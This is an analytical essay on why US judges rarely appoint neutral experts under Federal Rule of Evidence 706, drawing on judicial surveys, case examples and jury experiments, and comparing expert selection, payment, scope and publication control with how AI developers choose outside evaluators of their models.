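# Why neutral expert mechanisms go unused and what that predicts for AI evaluators

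## What is a neutral expert, and how does it differ from an expert hired by one side?

A neutral expert is chosen by someone other than the parties to a dispute and answers to none of them. A party-commissioned expert, the more familiar kind, is chosen and paid by a party with a stake in the answer. Courts in the United States have long had the power to call neutral experts but seldom use it, and a proposal for a "science court", where scientists would argue disputed facts before scientist judges, never became an institution. The distinction now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build AI models mostly choose which outsiders examine those models.

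A lawsuit over a school site shows why a judge might want a neutral expert. Cecil and Willging (1993) recount the case from an interview with the judge in *Court-Appointed Experts*, a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. The plaintiffs alleged that a planned school for children with multiple handicaps would stand on a seismic fault. Both sides brought outstanding experts, who contradicted each other bitterly and, in the judge's words, "had become advocates". The judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to meet their burden of proof, but that seemed unfair to him because the defendants had refused testing that might have settled the question. He was also reluctant to decide a matter of children's safety without addressing the substance. So he reopened the case after the trial and appointed his own expert, who recommended specific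 tests. The judge ordered the tests, the results ruled out the alleged danger, and he declined to stop construction.

Cecil and Willging don't name the case, but it is probably *Students of California School for the Blind v. Honig* (9th Cir. 1984), a suit over the seismic safety of the school's new campus at Fremont. If so, California argued on appeal that the judge should not have appointed the expert and that the expert was unqualified, according to Quimbee's brief of the case. The appeals court upheld the order for more tests. The state had finished its safety study by the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, and the majority held the appeal moot. Education Week (1985) reported that three justices dissented, and that Thurgood Marshall wrote that he was not convinced the state had completed the study properly. The neutral expert got the tests done, which the hired experts had not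 managed, but people continued to argue about them.

### Why the judge heard only two hired experts

The school case began, as nearly all American cases do, under an adversarial system, in which the parties rather than the judge gather and present the evidence. Each side picks its own witnesses, and the other side tries to expose their weaknesses by questioning them in court, which is called cross-examination. A party has limited room to shape what the court hears from eyewitnesses, since only so many people saw an accident, but a party that dislikes one expert's opinion can hire another expert. As Rubinfeld and Cecil (2018) point out in *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*, the opponent and the jury will usually never learn that the first expert existed.

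Suppose nine in ten qualified geologists would call a site safe and one in ten would call it dangerous. A party that consults ten at random has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, of finding at least one who will call it dangerous. With twenty consultations, the chance is about 88%. The court then hears one geologist from each side. Both may be honest, but nothing in the courtroom reveals that geologists are split nine to one.

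Cross-examination is supposed to correct for this, and sometimes it does. But experts usually know far more about their subject than the lawyer questioning them, and the judge and jurors usually know less than the lawyer. Rubinfeld and Cecil add that parties select some experts partly for their record of withstanding cross-examination, while an inexperienced witness whose science is sound may be easy to fluster.

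In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges gatekeepers of expert testimony. When the other side challenges an expert, the judge may admit the testimony only if the expert probably used sound methods and applied them properly to the facts. The judge may consider whether the theory is testable, whether it has gone through peer review, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely scientists accept it. This helps exclude quackery but does little for the judge in the school case, because two competent experts who contradict each other can both pass. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) cautions judges against preferring one valid theory to another at this stage.

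### What Rule 706 permits

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert witness. Judges had this power before Congress enacted the rules in 1975, so the rule mostly supplies a procedure for using it. The official text, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, reads as follows.

Either party or the judge may propose appointing an expert. The judge can order the parties to explain why no expert should be appointed, and can ask them to nominate candidates. The judge then appoints someone the parties agree on or someone the judge chooses, provided that person consents. The judge must tell the expert what their duties are, either in writing or at a conference the parties can join. The expert must report any findings to the parties. Any party may question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert as a witness, and cross-examine the expert, even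 if that party called them. The judge may tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. The parties can still call their own experts in addition to the Rule 706 expert.

The judge sets the court-appointed expert's fee. Public money covers it in criminal cases and in civil cases about compensation for property the government takes. In every other civil case the parties pay, in whatever shares the judge directs. The judiciary's governing conference rejected public funding for experts in civil cases in 1953, according to the drafters' notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*. In the same notes, the drafters explained that they wrote the rule because they worried about parties shopping for experts, experts who would say anything for money, and reputable scientists who stayed away from courts. They also expected the rule to work even if judges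 rarely used it, because the possibility of an appointment would have a "sobering effect" on hired experts and the people hiring them.

The text leaves much to the judge, so practice varies. Of the 66 appointments that Cecil and Willging asked about, the judge made 41 without any suggestion from the parties. In 29 of those 41, the judge found the expert through personal or professional contacts, and some judges asked friends to serve. Only 18 experts came from lists that one or more parties had supplied. An earlier paper, *Court-Appointed Experts* (Willging, 1986), describes a more formal method in which a professional body supplies a list, each party strikes some names, and the judge picks from the rest.

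The instructions judges give neutral experts vary just as much. One judge told his expert to determine whether the device in a patent case infringed, which was the central question. Another wanted only help in following the testimony, with no opinion on the dispute. In the School for the Blind litigation, the court asked both parties to propose instructions, then wrote its own, and allowed the expert to visit the site and to interview every witness on the record.

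Deciding what to tell the jury is harder. Opponents of the rule have long complained that jurors will treat a court's expert as "anointed, not appointed". *Counsel Courts Keep* (Hartman and Krevans, 2013), a guide to neutral experts in patent cases, describes a trial in which the judge told the jury that the court had appointed the expert, but that they should not give the expert's opinion extra weight for that reason. The jury's verdict did not entirely follow the expert's opinion. This one case shows that jurors can disagree with a neutral expert, but not how often they do.

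### Technical advisors and special masters

A technical advisor is easy to confuse with a Rule 706 expert, but the advisor explains technical matters to the judge in private and does not testify. Rubinfeld and Cecil compare the role to that of a law clerk who helps with science instead of law. An appeals court in 1988 described the advisor as a "sounding board for the judge", someone who helps with the jargon and the theory but contributes no evidence. Because the advisor does not testify, the parties cannot cross-examine them, and a party may lose a case partly on advice it never heard. Some appeals courts therefore now expect safeguards: an open selection procedure, written limits on the job, a ban on using information from outside the case, and a report or record of what the advisor told the judge.

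A special master takes over part of the judge's work and is paid by the parties. The master can run hearings, issue orders to the parties and recommend findings, which the judge must usually consider afresh if a party objects. Hartman and Krevans note that masters in patent cases are nearly always lawyers, often with no more than a bachelor's degree in a technical subject, so a court that appoints one may gain more time than expertise. The Constitution also limits the use of masters, because the parties have a right to a judge. When a trial court referred a government motion against Microsoft to a special master in the 1990s, the appeals court cancelled the referral and said a Rule 706 expert would have been far better, because both sides could have cross-examined the expert.

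In practice the roles overlap. Rule 706 has no provision on private conversations between judge and expert. More than half of the judges who answered Cecil and Willging's question about such conversations had held them, though about half of the judges kept to procedural matters such as the expert's availability. In one long trial the expert sat beside the judge, with the parties' permission, and discussed the evidence with him during breaks. Neither told the parties what they had discussed.

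### What an AI evaluator does and needs

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer (the company that builds and releases an AI model) that tests the model or examines the developer's safety practices. Developers also test their own models and can see everything, but they may go easy on themselves. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US Commerce Department agency, describes self-assessment as a useful start but unlikely to be sufficient. It lists questions that an outside audit should cover, including whether the system performs as the developer claims, whether the developer has reduced the risks far enough, and whether someone with real authority who did not help build the system reviews it internally.

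*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. Some of its contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more evaluation, but they also know how the work is done. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to examine deliberate misuse (such as help with a cyberattack), unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

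For this an evaluator needs several things that only the developer can give:

- **Access to the model.** Anyone can test a public product. But a model can do harm inside a company before the public ever sees it, and some checks require a look at the model's internals.
- **Documents and people.** Training records, the minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff bear on whether a developer does what it claims to do.
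- **Time.** The evaluator has to finish before the answer stops being useful, and then come back, because developers change their systems constantly and a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
- **Permission to publish.** Much of what the evaluator sees is confidential, sometimes for good reason, so the developer usually has some say over what comes out.

Most outside assessments rely only on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers give evaluators more access, they do it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. California was in a similar position in the school case, because it held the site and testing could not start until the state allowed it. But the judge in that case could order the tests, while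 an evaluator without such authority behind it has to ask the developer for access.

### Four separate questions

The word "independent" is too imprecise here. It helps to ask separately who selects the expert, who pays, who sets the scope of the work, and who controls publication, because these are often different parties.

| Expert | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
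|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party-commissioned expert in a lawsuit | One party | That party | That party | That party, which can leave the expert uncalled |
| Rule 706 expert in an ordinary civil case | The judge | The parties, in shares the judge sets | The judge | No party: the findings go to all of them |
| Technical advisor | The judge | No fixed rule | The judge | The judge, subject to any duty to keep a record |
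| AI evaluator with confidential access | The developer, by granting access | Depends on the contract | Negotiated, with strong influence from the developer | Negotiated, likewise |
| AI evaluator using public products only | The evaluator | The evaluator's funders | The evaluator, within what the public can reach | The evaluator |

Being paid by the disputing parties compromises a Rule 706 expert less than it seems to, because neither party can choose the expert, negotiate the fee or suppress the findings. The evaluator in the last row is independent of the developer on every count, but may lack the access needed to answer the question that matters.

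None of the four questions settles whether the expert has an open mind. Cecil and Willging use "neutral" in a stricter sense than the one based on selection. Their neutral expert answers in line with generally accepted knowledge, "without regard to the interests advanced by either party". They would rule out people with strong ideological or professional interests in the matter, as well as those with financial ones. A judge's old friend might fail that standard even after taking nothing from either side. So might a medical school panel in a malpractice case that affects doctors' freedom to practise as they see fit. One judge gave up on appointing an expert because everyone in the field had ties to government or industry, the two parties in the case. Other judges found that the best candidates had already taken a public position on the disputed question, as one might expect of people who know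 a subject well.

An AI evaluator who has never taken a developer's money may likewise have held firm views for years on how dangerous advanced models are, and so may the foundation that funds the work. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and evaluators. These are sensible measures against the influence of money and careers, but they would not do much about firm views. Rule 706 addresses this problem by letting any party cross-examine the expert or bring a rival one. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator is probably to publish its scope and methods along with its verdict, as NTIA recommends, so that people who suspect bias can check the work.

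## How rarely do judges appoint neutral experts, and what reasons do they give?

In January 1988, two researchers at the Federal Judicial Center mailed a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges in the United States. A member of the Center's board had asked why judges so rarely appointed experts under Rule 706. Until then, people had inferred that such appointments were rare because published court opinions seldom mentioned the rule. The questionnaire asked whether the judge had ever appointed an expert under the rule, how many times, and whether such experts were likely to help in certain types of cases.

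The judges returned 431 questionnaires, a response rate of 80%. Cecil and Willging then telephoned those who had appointed an expert, completing 68 interviews of about half an hour each. They also interviewed 21 judges who had never appointed one, chosen because they had written substantial comments on the questionnaire.

### How many appointments judges made

Eighty-six of the 431 judges, or 20%, had appointed at least one expert. Of those, 45 had done it exactly once, 31 had done it two to four times, six had done it five to nine times, and three had done it ten to nineteen times. One judge had done it more than twenty times. By taking the midpoint of each range, Cecil and Willging estimated about 225 appointments in total. (The first four groups already add up to about 224 on that method, so the estimate seems to leave out the judge with more than twenty. The real number is probably closer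 to 250.)

If the judges who replied had served seven years on average, which is a guess, together they made about 35 appointments a year. Federal courts finished 9,263 civil cases during or after trial in the year to June 1990, so there was roughly one appointment for every 200 trials. Even if the guess is off by a factor of two, appointments would still be uncommon.

Judges rarely appointed experts even though their trials often involved technical evidence. Cecil and Willging asked 38 judges who had appointed one expert about their most recent trial, and 29 said it had involved scientific or technical evidence. Years later, Joe Cecil recalled in CancerNetwork's *Judges urged appoint their own expert witnesses* that the researchers had found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than actual appointments.

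Yet 87% of the 385 judges who answered the question thought neutral experts were likely to help in at least some cases, as did 67% of the judges who had never appointed one. More than half named patent cases, but the actual appointments covered a wider range. Judges had appointed doctors in 24 of the cases they described, engineers or computer specialists in 15, and accountants in 12. The rest included a botanist who knew about wetland plants, a specialist in prisons, and a theologian who testified about secular humanism.

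Judges also use the rule by threatening to appoint an expert, and a threat that works doesn't show up in the count of appointments. About a third of the judges who had appointed one expert had also used the threat to encourage a settlement. One judge said that when the parties' experts agree on almost nothing, a judge can "huff and puff" about bringing in someone independent. Another, who had never appointed anyone, found that lawyers either settled or toned down their expert's position once he raised the subject. The rule therefore has somewhat more effect than the totals suggest, though nobody has measured how much more.

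### The reasons judges gave

Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Of these, 63 had appointed an expert and 18 had not. Each judge could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not appointing | Judges, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| The need is extraordinary | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral person | 14 |
| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
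| Need noticed too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

Thirty-two of the 45 judges who had appointed one expert said they hadn't done so again because the right circumstances had not come up. This was the most common reason but also the least informative, because whether a case is extraordinary depends on the judge's own standard. The kinds of case that judges named as suitable were often rare. Only 96 patent cases and one antitrust case went to trial in the year to June 1990. But the experts they appointed most often were doctors in injury cases, which are common in civil courts. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) cites a study of the late 1980s and early 1990s in which injury cases made up 70% of the California damages trials.

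Judges usually considered a case extraordinary when the hired experts had failed them and something else was also at stake. In one case, a family blamed its injuries on a contaminated water supply, but its lawyer had not hired an expert to show that the children were hurt. The judge could have ruled for the defendant without a trial, and suggested he would have if no children had been involved, but he appointed an expert instead. Some judges thought the rule was used about as often as it should be. One said that experts often differ, "but not in a crazy way".

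Respect for the adversarial system probably explains much of this high bar. A judge who believes that the parties should supply the evidence will see few cases that need a court-appointed expert. One judge, who had been a litigator for thirty years, said he didn't know why he would be better equipped than the lawyers to find a top-flight expert. Another said that if a lawyer fails to explain the basis for a case, "that's his problem". Several judges would appoint an expert only if the parties consented. Rule 706 does not require consent, so these judges gave each side a veto that the rule does not. Parties sometimes asked a higher court to stop an appointment, but the judge kept the authority to appoint in every instance the researchers heard of.

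The order of the reasons depends heavily on which judges answered. Of the 18 judges who had never appointed an expert, 13 (72%) cited the adversarial system, compared with 26 of the 63 who had (41%). Most judges have never appointed an expert, so the table, which draws mainly on those who have, probably understates how much this reason matters. Eighteen judges with strong enough views to write comments are an unreliable sample, but the gap is large.

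Judges sometimes notice too late that they need an expert, partly because they wait to see whether the case will settle. If a judge appoints an expert early and the case then settles, the parties may have paid for nothing. One judge who had never appointed an expert described this worry as getting "all dressed up with no place to go". The worry was reasonable, since nine of 22 cases in which the judge appointed an expert before trial settled before the expert had reported or offered any advice. But a judge who waits may learn only from the witness lists at the last pretrial conference that nobody will testify on a crucial technical point. By then there may be no time to recruit an expert, let them study the case, and let the parties question them.

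A judge can pause a trial while an expert works if there is no jury, but cannot readily send jurors home for several weeks. Twenty-one judges appointed their expert just before or during a trial, and all but one of those trials had no jury. In the exception, the appointment was easy because the expert was a handwriting analyst whom the court already knew. Only about one in five of the cases in which a neutral expert testified was a jury trial, and Cecil and Willging suspected that the difficulty of pausing jury trials was one reason.

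Judges seldom use the rule, so there is little guidance on how to use it, which keeps them unfamiliar with it. One judge who didn't know the procedure guessed that it "could be a pain in the ass". But unfamiliarity seems unlikely to be a main cause, because judges who have appointed one expert know how to do it, and more than half of them had not appointed a second. Some may have been waiting for another suitable case, but then the reason would be the high bar for appointment, not unfamiliarity.

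### What judges do instead

Judges who had never appointed a neutral expert had still faced the problem that Rule 706 addresses. Of the 16 who answered the question, 15 had presided over a case in which the two sides' experts were ready to take opposite positions on a highly technical subject. Many had also seen one side fail to present any proper evidence on such a subject. None of them would have appointed an expert to make up for this, though one said he might look for a volunteer lawyer who could then seek a volunteer expert.

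The judges also had other methods, and several questioned the experts themselves. One liked to push an expert's idea to an extreme to see how far the expert would follow it, and said he had rarely seen expert evidence that ended up evenly balanced. In a complicated contract case, another judge made the lawyers go through the expense records and mark every disagreement. They turned out to disagree mostly about who was liable and hardly at all about the amounts. A third, who called court-appointed experts "a corruption of the jury system", screened the qualifications of the parties' experts before trial and held them to what they had disclosed in advance. In one extremely complex case, he ordered each party to ask the other to admit every fact it wanted to prove, and tried only the facts that the other side denied.

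One judge ordered the lawyers in each of her patent cases to discuss whether an impartial expert would help, but she had never found it necessary to appoint one.

These methods use people already in the courtroom and cost less than a neutral expert, and a judge can ask questions without anyone's agreement. They work best when the experts disagree less than they seem to, or when one of them is bluffing. They help less when two competent experts really disagree, because the judge still has to decide between them without knowing the field.

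Some judges find that Rule 706 offers the wrong kind of help. In his speech *Experts in the Courthouse*, Kaplan (2005), a federal trial judge in New York, describes Rule 706 experts as having limited application because they don't provide ongoing, interactive guidance. He would have liked such guidance when he presided over a large group of lawsuits about a diabetes drug. He preferred technical advisors, who could also explain which assumptions divide the parties' experts. He worried more about judges' ignorance than about their deferring too much to an advisor, although he conceded that the second risk was real.

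### How payment stops an appointment

Only 14 of the 81 judges mentioned payment, but other answers suggest it matters more than that count indicates. Nineteen judges proposed changes to Rule 706 to make neutral experts more useful. Ten of them wanted a clearer way to pay the expert, the most common suggestion.

In an ordinary civil case, payment works as follows:

1. **The judge sets the terms.** These include a rate and perhaps a ceiling on the total. Most judges have the parties split the fee, and the loser later reimburses the winner for its share.
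2. **The parties pay as the work goes on.** The expert may finish long before the case does, so the judge can order payment in advance or in instalments. Some judges had the parties pay into an account and paid the expert from that.
3. **The expert reports.** If the findings favour one side, the other side now owes money to a witness who has just damaged its case, on top of what it pays its own expert. One judge called this "a bitter pill".
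4. **A party may refuse to pay.** The judge can hold a hearing and order payment, which interrupts the case and makes the parties angrier with each other. Or the judge can put the matter off, which leaves the expert unpaid for an indefinite period.

Parties refused to pay only occasionally, but in several cases the judge had to issue an injunction to get the money. Judges repeatedly told Cecil and Willging that they were uneasy about hiring an expert they might be unable to pay on time. Several therefore appointed experts only when the parties consented. The payment problem thus gives the parties another veto, even when the judge has no objection in principle to appointing an expert without their consent.

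Payment is even harder to arrange when one side has no money, because the judge can't usefully split the expert's fee. Appeals courts have confirmed that the judge may make the other side advance the full amount, but when asked what they would do, judges often said they would rather decide the case as best they could on the evidence they had. If the judge instead waits until the end and charges the loser, the expert will be paid only if the side with money loses, which gives the expert a financial interest in the result. The federal manual on complex litigation warned judges about this.

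Cecil and Willging found six appointments in cases with an indigent party. In three of them, prisoners had sued over their treatment or conditions. The judges in those cases expected the state to pay and had some reason to think the complaints had merit. In another case, an indigent family said that toxic chemicals had made them ill, and the judge doubted the integrity of the defendant's expert testimony. He was especially reluctant to rule without better evidence because a loss would have barred the children from suing later. The defendant eventually agreed to pay for the neutral expert, which removed most of the difficulty.

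A party's lack of money can therefore either prompt a judge to appoint an expert or prevent the appointment. Among the 45 judges who had appointed one expert, 13 had done so because at least one party offered no expert testimony, typically because it could not afford any. But when a party has no money at all, the judge may have no acceptable way to supply the missing testimony.

Public funding alone does not seem to lead judges to appoint neutral experts in large numbers. In the criminal and property cases where the government already pays, the researchers found only a handful of appointments of either kind. Judges who had made such appointments reported little trouble. Of the four who had appointed experts to assess a defendant's physical or mental condition, three had no difficulty with payment, and the fourth met some reluctance from the Department of Justice, which then paid promptly.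 This is weak evidence about the effect of public funding, because a separate law already provides funding for experts to assist poor defendants, which may reduce the need for a neutral one.

Technical advisors are even harder to pay for. Cecil and Willging knew of only two that the judiciary's administrative office had agreed to fund, both in cases where the plaintiff had been injured as a child. In 2005 Kaplan was still asking for rules on how to pay them.

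### Is there a shortage of neutral experts?

A good list of willing neutral experts should produce more appointments if judges would appoint them but can't find any, though it will go unused if judges mostly don't want them.

The survey may understate how hard it is to find neutral experts. Only six of the 66 judges who answered the question had trouble finding one willing to serve, but 29 of the 66 had used their own contacts, which not every judge has. One asked his wife, who worked in the relevant field, to suggest candidates and a suitable rate of pay. Hess (2001), in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, suggests that judges who appoint experts may be the ones who happen to know scientists.

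All 66 judges had also eventually appointed an expert, so six in 66 is a minimum that leaves out judges who searched, failed and gave up. Cecil and Willging heard of some such failures from judges who had never made an appointment. One had needed somebody to assess the value and authenticity of a product, but no potential expert was interested.

Still, judges who looked beyond their own acquaintances generally found experts. Nine contacted nearby institutions, mostly medical schools or medical associations. One judge with asbestos cases wrote to the American Medical Association and two specialist boards asking for experts who were not aligned with either side. He said they were "all very helpful", and he got about a dozen names.

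Scientists seem fairly willing too. Diamond and Lempert surveyed distinguished scientists and engineers with the help of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and a majority said they would take part in a lawsuit if asked. Those who had refused most often cited lack of time or a request outside their expertise. Dissatisfaction with legal procedures deterred some. The survey covered lawsuits in general, where most requests presumably come from one of the parties, so it doesn't show how many would serve as court-appointed experts. But the American Bar Foundation's *Science and the Legal System* reports that some respondents disliked adversarial proceedings, and a neutral role ought to be more attractive to such people.

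There have been several attempts to give judges names of possible experts. In the federal court for western Pennsylvania, a local rule let judges refer a case to an impartial doctor from a panel chosen by the local medical association after consulting the local bar association. This gave judges a ready-made procedure and a supply of the kind of expert they appointed most often. By 1993, Cecil and Willging understood that the programme was inactive. They did not explain why, and this is only one panel, but a shortage of doctors' names is an unlikely reason.

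The most ambitious attempt was Court Appointed Scientific Experts (CASE), which the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) launched in the fall of 1998 as a five-year demonstration. A federal judge who wanted an expert could call the project and describe the case, and its staff would recommend a suitable scientist or engineer who was willing to serve. One panel recruited candidates who could explain technical matters to lay people, while other committees prepared guidance for judges and experts and wrote rules on conflicts of interest. Hess describes the project's backing as formidable. Two foundations paid for it, an appeals court judge chaired its advisory committee, and Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer endorsed it. Duke University's Private Adjudication Center set up a registry of independent scientific and technical experts around the same time.

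CASE addressed several of the obstacles in the table by offering judges names of experts, a procedure, and some reassurance that asking for help was proper. Thomas Willging told The Christian Science Monitor in 1999 (*When trial judges need a science teacher*) that some judges did not know where to find experts and had no clear rules for using them, while others were reluctant to add the expense. He also said some felt they already understood the evidence well enough. A referral service can help judges who lack names or rules, but it does little for those who see no need for an expert, and the parties still have to pay.

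Hess expected the project to increase appointments. This worried him enough to propose new limits on technical advisors, who would threaten the adversarial system less if they remained rare. The best check on his prediction would be the number of judges who called CASE or Duke and then appointed someone. Without those figures, the evidence is indirect, and it does not suggest a surge. In late 2005, two years after the planned end of the CASE demonstration, Kaplan described the ways a judge could get expert help and mentioned neither service. He was already keen on neutral advice, and he asked for a set of procedures on disclosure, bias and pay.

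Most judges had not looked for a neutral expert, and in most fields those who looked found one, so a shortage of neutral people does not seem to be the main reason appointments are rare. A shortage is probably an obstacle in some fields, especially small ones where everybody works for one side or the other.

### What surveys have found since 1993

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges again in November 1998, mailing questionnaires to all 619 then active. Krafka and colleagues listed 17 ways to manage expert evidence, including appointing an expert under Rule 706, and asked judges whether they would use each one only in cases with difficult technical evidence, in cases with various kinds of expert evidence, or not at all. For Rule 706, 74% chose "not at all", according to Jurs (2013), in *Utilization of Rules 614 and 706 in Fact-Finding*. By contrast, 93.6% would question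 experts from the bench.

This result does not necessarily show that support has collapsed since 1988, when 87% of judges thought such experts likely to be helpful, because the two surveys asked different questions. The first asked whether neutral experts would help in certain types of cases, and the second asked what judges would do themselves. A judge can sincerely answer yes to one and no to the other.

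In the Federal Judicial Center's summary of the 1998 survey, the two problems with expert testimony that judges mentioned most were experts who were not objective and excessive expense. Appointing a neutral expert under Rule 706 offers a remedy for the first problem but adds to the second. A judge who distrusts a hired expert can instead exclude the testimony, without having to find or pay anyone else. Krafka and colleagues report that judges were more likely in 1998 than in 1991 to examine expert testimony before trial and then limit or exclude it, a change that followed *Daubert*.

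State judges were somewhat more open to appointing experts. Jurs cites a 1999 survey by Shirley Dobbin and colleagues in which 57% said they would never appoint an independent expert and 31% said they would. *State Trial Judge Use of Court Appointed Experts* (Domitrovich, Merlino and Richardson, 2010) reports a survey of judges in Texas, Michigan, Indiana and Arizona about the types of experts they appointed most often.

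To revisit why judges rarely appoint independent experts, Jurs wrote to 209 judges on the highest trial courts of Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota, and 118 replied. Only 26 of them (22%) had ever appointed one. Judges with more than ten years on the bench were more likely to have done so (29%) than those with less (12.5%), as one would expect if suitable cases arise only occasionally. The states' different standards for admitting expert evidence made almost no difference to how judges used the methods he asked about.

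He then offered the judges four explanations for the general reluctance to appoint experts, with space to add others. Most judges (77%) chose concern about interfering with the adversarial system, 58% chose the rarity of suitable cases, and 52.5% agreed that the parties' own experts made independent ones unnecessary. Only about 31% chose lack of knowledge about the procedure. Many judges wrote in cost as a reason.

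Jurs contrasts this with the 1988 survey, in which 62% of judges cited rarity and 48% cited the adversarial system. Much of the shift probably comes from who answered, rather than from judges growing more attached to the adversarial system. More than three-quarters of the judges in the 1988 group had appointed an expert, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in Jurs's group. If the 1988 group had contained the same mix of judges who had and hadn't appointed experts as Jurs's, about 65% would have cited the adversarial system. The survey format could account for much of the rest of the shift, because Jurs's judges picked from a printed list, and people agree with a reason more readily than they think of it themselves.

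The two surveys agree more than they seem to. Judges who don't appoint neutral experts mostly say that it isn't their place to. Their actual reasons may differ, since this one sounds more dignified than a dislike of paperwork or of arguments over fees. Neither survey could check judges' answers against what they did in particular cases.

The similar totals, 20% in 1988 and 22% in Jurs's survey, are weak evidence about any trend because the first comes from federal judges nationwide and the second from state judges in three Midwestern states. Cecil told CancerNetwork that appointments were still rare but increasing somewhat, though he gave no figures. None of these later surveys asked federal judges nationally how many experts they had appointed, so the usual federal figure still comes from questionnaires that are almost 39 years old. The later surveys also largely did not measure the payment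 problem. Nobody in this research has followed cases from the start to see how often judges consider a neutral expert and when the idea is dropped.

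## Why do the parties themselves seldom ask for a neutral expert?

Parties could counter judges' reluctance by pressing for neutral experts, but they hardly ever do. Cecil and Willging asked judges who had first suggested the appointment, and 54 of the 61 who answered said they had suggested it themselves. In the other seven cases, the plaintiff made the first suggestion twice, the defendant twice, and both sides together three times. One plaintiff who asked for a panel of experts had also recommended one in related lawsuits elsewhere, apparently as part of a wider strategy.

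Parties seldom fought the judge's suggestion either. In 52 of 68 cases, neither side formally opposed the appointment. In the other 16, the objections concerned how to share the expert's fee, which issues the expert would address, and the expert's impartiality. These figures probably understate the resistance, because they come only from appointments that went ahead. Cecil and Willging also interviewed judges who had considered an appointment and dropped it, several of them because a party objected. A lawyer may also think it unwise to oppose a judge who wants help. Few of the parties who went along with an appointment showed enthusiasm for it.

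The record shows even less use of neutral experts in ordinary trials. In *Expert Evidence*, Gross (1991) reviewed reports of 529 civil jury trials in California state courts in 1985 and 1986. The parties' experts made 1,748 appearances. In 57% of the trials, or about 300, experts from the same general field testified on opposite sides. The reports mentioned no court-appointed experts, although California's evidence code lets judges appoint them much as Rule 706 does. The reports came from a weekly digest of verdicts, which may have missed one or two. Still, either side in those trials could have asked for a neutral opinion on a question that divided the experts, and it seems that nobody obtained one.

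Gross doubts that the fee is the real reason, because the same lawyers spend large sums on their own experts. Several courts also tested this, more or less by accident, when they assembled panels of doctors who were willing to serve, in some places at public expense. The best-known panel began work in New York in the early 1950s. Even in its first two years, only 3% to 6% of the injury trials in the affected counties used one of its doctors, and by 1976 it had generally fallen out of use. A panel in Los Angeles went 22 months without an appointment.

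### How much a neutral expert affects the result

Parties have good reason to be wary of neutral experts. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue was decided in line with the expert's advice or testimony. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes. Only two said no, and both had decided on legal grounds separate from the technical question. Of the other five, three had combined the expert's information with other evidence, and two said the expert had merely explained the technical issues.

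A judge who agrees with an expert may have reached the same answer independently. In 21 of the 51 cases, the judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not even the main one. But some of the jury cases are hard to explain without the expert's influence. In one, a large group of workers claimed injuries from their working conditions, and a court-appointed physician examined every worker. The jury followed the physician's finding in each case, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. In a series of 16 asbestos cases, juries agreed with the court's expert 13 times on whether the plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease.

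An experiment from around the same time seems to contradict this. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated as jurors and the rest served as alternates. The expert testified about either rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph test, for either a party or the court, and the testimony was either one-sided or balanced. A control group saw no expert. The jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than the party's, and those who deliberated were less responsive to what the court's expert said.

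The two findings can both hold because they concern different situations. Brekke and colleagues tested whether court appointment gives an expert's testimony more weight, and found that it did not. The judges in the survey had appointed experts in cases where one side had no credible expert or the two sides' experts were evenly matched. Almost any competent witness will affect the result when there is little else to go on. Most of those cases also had no jury, so the judge who chose the witness usually weighed the testimony too, and one judge called his expert "probably the most wonderful man I ever met".

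A later experiment came closer to what parties worry about. In *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, Cooper and Hall (2000) gave mock jurors a car-accident case in which each side's medical expert testified. In some versions, a third, court-appointed expert then agreed with one of them. The jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favoured a corporate defendant. If real jurors behave the same way, a company has little reason to ask for a neutral expert in a jury trial, because an unfavourable report will hurt it and a favourable one may not help. This is limited evidence, from one experiment with one kind of accident, but it is consistent with the fact that corporate defendants seldom ask for a neutral expert.

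### Illustration 1: ten private consultations or one neutral draw

Suppose one doctor in five would support a plaintiff's account of an injury, and that doctors form their views independently. (The numbers here and in the earlier example of the geologists are invented.) A plaintiff's lawyer who consults ten doctors has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one supporter. A judge who picks one doctor at random has a 20% chance of picking a supporter.

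If the plaintiff asked for a neutral doctor in addition to its own, there is an 80% chance that the neutral doctor would disagree with the plaintiff's doctor, and nobody could accuse the neutral doctor of being paid to take a side. If the plaintiff doesn't ask, the court will probably never learn that the profession is divided four to one against the plaintiff's doctor.

The search also takes little effort. A lawyer who stops at the first supporter, or after ten calls, will make between four and five calls on average. In practice it can take fewer, because lawyers do not search at random. Experts who testify can become known for their opinions, and Gross describes referral services that match lawyers with suitable witnesses. One service offered to have a specialist give an opinion orally first and write it down only if the lawyer wanted that, so an unhelpful opinion could go unrecorded. A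 developer that chooses its own AI evaluator may have some of the same freedom.

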